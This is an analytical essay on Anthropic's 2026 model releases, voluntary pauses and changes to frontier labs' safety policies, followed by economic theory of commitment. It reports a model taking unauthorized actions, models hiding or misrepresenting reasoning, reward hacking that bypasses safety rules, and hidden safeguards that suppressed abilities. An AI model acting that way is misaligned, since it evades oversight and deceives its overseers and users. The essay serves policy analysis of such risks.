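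The index combines many kinds of task, so a rival could have been closer in hacking than in general ability. Anthropic may also have been thinking about future releases. It had predicted in April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety. But in June Anthropic could not have pointed to an equally capable public model from another company, and the reason it gave was its improved safeguards.

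### Trouble after the release

Some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible to users. They reduced the model's abilities for people developing other frontier models, for example those working on training pipelines or chip designs. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized two days after the release, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Hidden safeguards are a problem for outside testers as well as customers, because a tester who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard has suppressed it.

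In mid-June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic had meanwhile worked with regulators on its safety systems and added a new classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws.

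The new classifier suggests that the safeguards Anthropic had called robust enough three weeks earlier could still be improved in the area that had worried the company in April. It does not prove that the earlier safeguards failed, since a government can have other reasons for restricting exports. For an outsider, the July return had one advantage over the June launch, in that someone other than Anthropic had a say in it.

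Access to the less restricted version widened more slowly. In June, Anthropic said it would soon offer Mythos 5 through a broader trusted access program. On October 6, it opened the expanded Cyber Verification Program, which offered Mythos 5.1, and moved the existing Glasswing members into a tier called Specialized Access.

### Doubts among staff

By autumn, concern had shifted from what users might do with a model to whether its developer could control it. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on September 1, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that Anthropic had interrupted some of its training. The company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

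On November 24 Mills published her account of fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers would find a way to control such models, while others doubted it and said the companies should stop training new models.

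Her sources gave two technical reasons for their concern. The first is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for those that succeed. More capable models get better at earning the reward in unintended ways, which can include bypassing a safety rule. The second is that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

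If that is right, a developer could run every test it had promised, get good results, and still not know how the model would behave after release.

The account relies on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot inspect the models or the tests. But it draws on more than two dozen sources, and neither company disputed its main point in the replies Mills reported. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might hold back even to its own detriment. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Sam Altman had also publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

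OpenAI's statement names no requirement, model or date, so outsiders have nothing to compare with the company's later releases. Even a visible slowdown in releases would be weak evidence that the requirements had an effect, since technical problems or a shortage of computing power could also delay a model.

Mills described one possible compromise, in which companies would keep their strongest models internal and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. The risks of internal deployment would remain.

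### The four measures of November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Four of these steps delay a model between training and release.

| What Anthropic delayed | Stated condition for going ahead | Known timing | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers good enough for more capable models | Began "recently"; no end date | Whether a new model comes out, but not the standard or the classifiers' results |
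| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls | None given | Almost nothing, since Anthropic did not name the model |
| Pretraining of the next model | Enough progress on security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | Whether Anthropic announces a start, but not what its computers are doing |
| Use of a new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days after the end of training | An experiment; no start date given | Nothing without knowing when training ended and research use began |

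Press reports often conflated these. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei accurately on the pause in general release, but also presented it as a six-week delay. The six weeks apply to the pretraining of a model that does not exist yet. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The pause in general release applies to models that were close to launch, and it could be shorter than six weeks or much longer.

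Amodei gave a reason for each delay. In the passage that Johnson quoted, Amodei said the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In June Anthropic had called its safeguards robust enough for Fable 5. Both statements can be true, since a stronger model needs stronger safeguards, but in both cases Anthropic set the standard and judged whether it had been met. Anthropic also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei described that delay in the past tense, which leaves open whether it had ended.

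Amodei put off pretraining mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage, which states that no safety or security incident led to the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Requiring progress as well as a minimum delay is better than setting a date alone, but Amodei did not say how much progress would be enough.

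The 14-day wait is the only measure with an exact length. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called it a first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants legislation to require a longer wait across the industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait Anthropic is trying is less than a quarter as long.

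None of the four conditions, as Amodei described them, depends on what rivals do, so a competitor releasing a model would not satisfy any of them. But the measures are voluntary, and he wrote only that Anthropic hoped to formalize its steps over time. He still considered a full halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His one condition for stopping altogether was that Anthropic come to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and only Anthropic can say whether that condition has been met.

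### The timing of Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable public model, on November 9. Three weeks later it disclosed that it had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models. It did not say when the pause began, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.2 was released before or after that.

The simplest reading is that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and then decided that its classifiers were not good enough for the next models. If so, the pause did Anthropic little harm at first, because it had just put its best model on sale. But Anthropic may have paused other launches earlier and let Fable 5.2 go ahead because it was less dangerous or closer to ready. In that case, Anthropic was already applying a rule for which models were acceptable, and outsiders would want to know what the rule was.

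The pretraining decision is a little easier to date. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned it to Mills for the article of November 24, which appeared six days before the essay. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, training was originally due to begin on November 20 or later. A longer delay would put that date earlier in November.

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He did not ask them to stop, so his call left Anthropic free to keep releasing stronger models, and the release of Fable 5.2 two months later did not contradict it.

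### How people reacted

On LessWrong, a commenter called Archimedes asked how anyone could know that the pretraining delay was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a new generation of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on post-training, the later stages that refine a model's behavior. If so, it would be presenting a normal gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that after such a public statement an employee would probably expose a deception. The risk of exposure gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a flattering description of something the company would have done anyway.

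Anthropic's reassignment of staff is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule, because it takes people away from making the next model more capable. Nolan reported that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic had also given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, nearly the same access as an employee, which could in principle let them see whether training had stopped.

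Even a genuine delay may not slow progress much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI development to estimate how much the pretraining pause would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The estimated delay is short mainly because other research continues while pretraining is paused.

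Lifland expected the 14-day wait to cause a longer delay if Anthropic applied it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. He estimated that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposed for the industry would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, though Lifland described both estimates as highly uncertain. They also measure only delay, and six weeks of work on security and alignment could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without the wait.

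Lifland welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic's best practices were good enough to justify its place in the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

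Investors were more enthusiastic. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened on November 30, less than two weeks after they began trading. Investors may have seen the essay as a sign of careful management, or they may have been relieved. Rumors had spread over the weekend, unconfirmed and disputed by some experts, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and Amodei now said that no incident lay behind the delay to pretraining. Rojas pointed out that the delay also left Anthropic's existing products on sale. The pause in general release was more likely to cost the company revenue, but many of that morning's headlines were about the six-week pretraining delay.

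## How have labs' safety policies changed under competition?

Amodei called Anthropic's delays of November 2026 voluntary. Some of them might have been compulsory under the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. OpenAI has also changed its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has changed its Frontier Safety Framework. Some of the three companies' revisions fix rules that did not work, others loosen rules because rivals might not follow them, and several could have been made for either reason.

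### The promise to pause

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with safeguards for models of a certain ability. ASL-2 covered the models that existed then, and ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft. If a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay deployment.

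Anthropic promised to meet the standards for ASL-4 and above but left them largely undefined, although it described the lower levels in detail. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that safeguards for models several generations away had been hard to specify. It had also expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and had hoped that governments would help by then.

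The company hoped the policy would make its own staff finish safeguards on time and encourage other developers to adopt similar rules. Both happened to some extent. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic. Amodei gives part of the credit to competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and finds that those companies soon take more interest in it.

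### From fixed tests to an argument

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes version 2.0, of October 2024, as a "more flexible and nuanced approach". Version 2.0 replaced the tests that version 1.0 had specified in advance with a required affirmative case, meaning evidence and argument that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic reasoned that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

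Requiring an affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is an improvement in principle. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is good enough, whereas with a fixed test, outsiders can compare the result with a published pass mark.

Version 2.0 also let Anthropic wait for six months of improvements to a model, rather than three, before repeating its full assessment. It dropped the required sixfold safety margin in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. The margin was meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous, but Anthropic concluded that the science of testing could not support one that precise.

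In its update notes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had missed several requirements in the policy's first year. It completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance.

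Anthropic responded to the late tests and the missing buffer by relaxing the rules it had not met, although the three-day delay was trivial and rushed tests are less informative.

### The revisions before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic revised the policy twice in the spring of 2025, shortly before it first released a model under ASL-3. Version 2.1, of March 31, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs. It also split the threshold for AI research into a lower one, AI R&D-4, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and a higher one, AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

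The same version dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. That may be true, but the old commitment would soon have required the company to define its tests for ASL-4.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which defines the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 dropped the requirement for all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision in its update notes.

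Anthropic defended the change in the changelog by explaining that ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make biological or chemical weapons. It thought these people were more likely to gain access through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

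The weakness of this argument is that a single thief can publish the weights, which gives everyone an unguarded copy. The timing also suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to meet the broader standard by launch day, though Anthropic did not give this reason in its changelog. However, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it, which a company seeking the least demanding reading of its own rules would be unlikely to do.

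### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described Anthropic's policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) dropped this language and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought every frontier developer should do. The table summarizes the two lists as they stood in July.

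| Ability that calls for stronger safeguards | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that misuse or theft by individuals and small teams will not make catastrophe much more likely |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Protection that also holds against well-funded teams |
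| Sabotage by a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems | Report on the model's abilities, behavior and monitoring | A strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating AI research | Security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming and outside review | Protection against the most capable states and against insiders, including the chief executive |

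Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not lower any safeguard already in place. Its old policy started with demanding requirements, which Anthropic could relax if rivals did not match them. The new policy starts with modest requirements and adds stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which one developer's restraint achieves little unless the others show restraint too. In its view, if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while the company's competitors raced ahead.

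Anthropic gave two more reasons in the announcement. One was that the capability thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those results could neither establish the danger nor rule it out. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. The other reason was slow progress in government. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Meanwhile, the research institute RAND had judged the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible".

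Vague thresholds are a reason to set clearer ones, but they do not by themselves justify giving up the pause. Anthropic's argument depends mainly on competition, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew its promise to pause before it had to choose between keeping that promise and falling behind.

Anthropic was, however, close to one of its thresholds, AI R&D-4. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach that threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Reaching AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a threshold resembling the higher one. Anthropic had already begun publishing sabotage risk reports voluntarily,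 so the change mainly removed an obligation rather than reducing its work.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of published document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, often with target dates. The goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic grades its own progress. The company says it will try not to weaken goals just because it has failed to reach them.

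The value of a roadmap depends on its goals. By April 2026 Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, but a company can launch a project without learning anything from it. Anthropic had also met a goal to produce an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards. That report may have had practical results, since two months later Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with its new models.

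The red-teaming goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a better example because it had a deadline and a measure of success, and Anthropic might have failed to reach it. In February, Anthropic set out to build an internal method that would find as many serious ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence of success. It reported finishing on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September.

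EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic added to its roadmap a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed. Writing the framework does not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. For each kind of threat, it estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and states whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If it defends the risk partly by arguing that rivals' models are already dangerous, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs.

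The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that it is "very unlikely" that a model shows severe misalignment everywhere without Anthropic having noticed. Four weaker claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Several of these show only that such misalignment is unlikely or somewhat unlikely. Together they can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they do not share a weakness. For example, a model that hid its aims well enough to pass the alignment tests might also have escaped notice in earlier generations.

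A Risk Report gives outsiders much more to challenge than a promise to be careful, but it is not a release condition. Anthropic could conclude that the risk was high, explain why it was going ahead, and still comply fully with the policy. The reports also follow a separate schedule from releases. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish one after recognizing those risks.

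### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

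A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had given exactly that impression "on more than a dozen occasions". The conversations were explicit because the commenter was asking whether the company had broken an earlier promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but concluded that it had "importantly broke[n] promises" that people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. His second post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic could change the new document at any time too.

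Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's new policy rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They considered three options for the company. It could pause as promised and fall behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but invoke the exception for rivals' behavior, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company will not follow.

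They also saw that a real pause, which Anthropic was giving up, would have been a costly signal that the danger was serious. It might have prompted governments to act when a worrying Risk Report would not. They feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models.

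Anthropic is right that its old policy contained an exception, but the exception was in a footnote, and critics are right that the policy gave the impression of a firm promise. Anthropic did not correct people who had that impression. It also benefited from its reputation. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. A right of revision in the small print is a poor answer to people who joined partly because of the RSP.

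The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's failings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost the company money. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and withheld them from general release until June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead.

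Anthropic withheld its most dangerous model, Mythos Preview, in the same period in which it dropped its promise to pause, which is some evidence that it still cared about restraint. But its reason was the model's hacking ability, and hacking is not among the thresholds in version 3.0 of the RSP or later versions. Earlier versions listed it only as an ability under assessment. The best-known decision to withhold a model in 2026 therefore rested on Anthropic's judgment at the time, and the RSP had no threshold for deciding when to release the model.

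### Four more versions, and a threshold crossed

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 stated that the company remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and version 3.2 gave more oversight to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had set the threshold at significant help toward a weapon far worse than COVID-19. In version 3.3, the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the level of help required is higher, because the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

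Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it can replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if a developer achieves that much in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

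Version 3.1 compared actual progress with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Version 3.4 added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress in the past. The difference matters if other sources of progress slow. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI, and automation restored it, AI would have doubled the rate. Yet Anthropic would not consider the July threshold crossed, because overall progress had not accelerated. Anthropic argued that the threshold was meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable purpose, but the revision still made the threshold harder to reach.

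Anthropic soon determined that it had "met this threshold", according to a stock market filing of November 10 quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its current models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain about this.

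Once a model reached the comparable threshold, AI R&D-5, Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required security against theft by states, and a pause if that security was not ready. Version 3.4 only recommends such security, and requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. The voluntary pauses that Amodei announced three weeks after the filing only partly fill this gap. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the 14-day wait before using new models for AI research to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

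### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision kept only the top two levels, "High" and "Critical", and applied them to a model's abilities before safeguards. OpenAI could release a model with High abilities if its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, while Critical abilities required safeguards during development as well. The revised framework is easier to follow because it separates what a model can do from how well OpenAI has contained it. The revision also removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other company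 policies, although fear of machine-written propaganda had been a main reason OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, defined "Critical Capability Levels" at which models would need stronger protection. If a model approached one of these levels before the protections were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other measures. A February 2025 revision recommended a security level for each capability and began to address models that deceive their developers. A September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation as a danger and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

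OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety policy in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added the closely related risk of manipulation to its own. Because both companies faced the same market, competition alone cannot explain both decisions.

By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all made some of their safety commitments conditional on what competitors did. Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors' behavior in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. In April, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite explained the problem more fully than its rivals' 2025 revisions, but it did not introduce the idea of conditional commitments.

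### Learning or competition?

A change to a safety policy is better explained by learning if it solves a problem the developer would have had even without rivals, and by competition if the developer's stated reason depends on what other developers do. Many changes have a sensible technical reason and also make it easier to release a model, and for those the published record supports either explanation.

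| Change | Effect on the developer's obligations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0: affirmative case replaces fixed tests | Mixed | Learning |
| RSP 2.1: new thresholds for state weapons programs and AI research | Stricter | Learning |
| RSP 3.0: Risk Reports, including some internal models | Stricter | Learning |
| RSP 3.1 to 3.3: clearer definitions, more oversight, new weapons threshold | Mixed | Learning |
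| Google DeepMind, 2025: deception, manipulation and internal deployment | Stricter | Learning |
| RSP 3.0: no promise to pause; strongest security only recommended | Looser | Competition |
| All three companies, 2024–2025: some obligations depend on rivals | Looser | Competition |
| RSP 2.0: longer interval between tests, no sixfold buffer | Looser | Either |
| RSP 2.1: no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Either |
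| RSP 2.2: fewer insiders covered by the security standard | Looser | Either |
| RSP 3.0 and 3.4: higher threshold for automated AI research | Looser | Either |
| RSP 3.4: full Risk Reports for at least 200 staff instead of all regular staff | Looser | Either |
| OpenAI, 2025: simpler levels | Mixed | Learning |
| OpenAI, 2025: persuasion removed | Looser | Either |

Developers' rules on when they must stop have mostly become looser. Their rules on what they must study and publish have become stricter in some places and looser in others, which is roughly what we would expect if developers were changing them only because they had learned more. The mostly one-way change in the stopping rules suggests competitive pressure, even where each change has a respectable reason, though early rules written with little evidence may simply have been too strict.

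A developer could remove much of the doubt by recording whether it was meeting a rule each time it relaxes one. Anthropic came close to this in October 2024, when it listed the requirements it had missed. When it excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, it explained why in its changelog but did not say whether it could have stopped them.

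## Why do promises to wait break, and what makes them hold?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and in 2026 the company withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to decide whether to pause. Economists have studied promises like this since the 1950s, mostly in bargaining and inflation. Their theory explains why even a sincere promise can fail and suggests which commitment devices might help it hold. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible.

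### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody lived. It could announce that it will never build dams or levees there, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But people know that once there are houses on the plain, it will make sense for the government to protect them, so they build there anyway and the government ends up building the levees.

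In this story, people choose where to live based on what they expect the government to do about levees. The government decides only afterwards, when it can no longer influence their choice. This is time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The government faces this problem even though it is neither short-sighted nor, in the paper's words, "stupid or evil". The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics noted that the problem affects many policy decisions, including the setting of tax rates.

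A lab that promises to wait for safeguards has less reason to keep the promise once it has received much of the benefit. The promise attracts recruits, reassures governments and gives the lab's engineers a reason to finish the safeguards on time. After the recruits have joined and the governments have turned to other matters, the lab still has to accept the disadvantages of waiting. And if the engineers expect the lab to launch whenever a rival does, they have less reason to hurry, just as people who expect the government to build levees have less reason to avoid a flood plain.

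A lab can also change its plans for good reasons, such as new tests showing that the model is less dangerous than it thought. But labs can usually foresee a rival's launch. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic predicted that other developers might soon have models like Mythos Preview. A lab that wants to keep its promise after a rival launches has to prepare, when it makes the promise, for the temptation to break it.

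Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. Labs can change their policies much faster. Anthropic's narrower security standard, for example, took effect eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. A delay of even a few months would stop a lab from rewriting a rule to suit a particular launch.

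### A promise in numbers

Suppose a lab has finished a model and promised not to release it until the safeguards are ready, which will take two more months. Waiting costs the lab 100 a month in lost business, or 300 a month once a rival has launched a similar model. Breaking the promise would cost it 400 in lost reputation and another 100 in harm that the lab itself bears, such as lawsuits. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

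Without a rival, waiting costs 200 and breaking the promise costs 500, so the lab waits. If a rival launches at the start of the two months, waiting costs 600, so the lab releases the model, even though it is as dangerous as before and the safeguards are no closer to being ready. If the rival launches when only one month remains, the remaining wait costs 300, so the lab keeps its promise.

An outsider who sees the lab wait while it has no rival learns only that the lab would lose more than 200 by breaking its promise. A lab that would lose 250 behaves exactly like one that would lose 5,000. Seeing a lab keep its promise without a rival is therefore weak evidence that it will keep it under pressure from one.

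We can draw only limited conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, because no rival was selling the public an equally capable model at the time. Waiting had downsides, but they would probably have been greater with a rival ahead.

### When reputation is enough

In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) asked whether fear of losing its reputation could make a government keep a promise of low inflation. In their model, the government benefits when inflation is higher than people expected, for example because this reduces unemployment or the real value of its debts. But people understand this and come to expect high inflation, so the government gets the inflation without the benefit.

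In Barro and Gordon's model, "temptation" is what the government gains today by breaking its rule, and "enforcement" is the present value of what it loses later because people stop believing it. A rule can last only if enforcement is at least as large as temptation. The same condition applies to the lab, where temptation is what it loses by waiting and enforcement is what it loses by breaking its promise.

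In their model, the government's cost in each period is

(*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, *a* measures how much inflation hurts and *b* how much a surprise helps. A government that nobody trusts chooses inflation of *b*/*a*. If people trust it to keep inflation at zero, it gains *b*²/2*a* by cheating. People then distrust it for one period, which costs it the same amount, but later. The government values a future loss at only a fraction *q* of a present one, so the punishment is always slightly too small, and reputation alone cannot sustain zero inflation.

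Reputation can sustain a less ambitious rule, with inflation of (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). This is about 5 percent of the inflation that a distrusted government would choose if *q* is 0.9, and a third if *q* is 0.5. Likewise, with a rival on the market and 500 to lose, the lab would keep a promise to wait for up to 50 days (500 divided by 300 a month), but not a promise to wait for two months.

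Much therefore depends on how highly the lab values the future. Barro and Gordon expect governments to value it less during a war, and executives who believe the next year will decide the AI race may do the same. Their reputation mechanism also fails if everyone knows when the last round will be, since nobody needs a reputation after that. A lab that expects the race to end once AI can automate AI research would have little reason to protect its reputation just before then, when its models might be most dangerous.

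A reputation that recovers instantly gives no protection against broken promises. Customers who complain about a broken promise but return for the next model do little to enforce it. Barro and Gordon's finding for changing conditions is in some ways more troubling. Their government keeps inflation unusually low in quiet times, when it gives up little by doing so, and this builds the credibility that it uses in emergencies. A lab might likewise show restraint in a quiet year to build credibility that it means to use later.

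### Bonds

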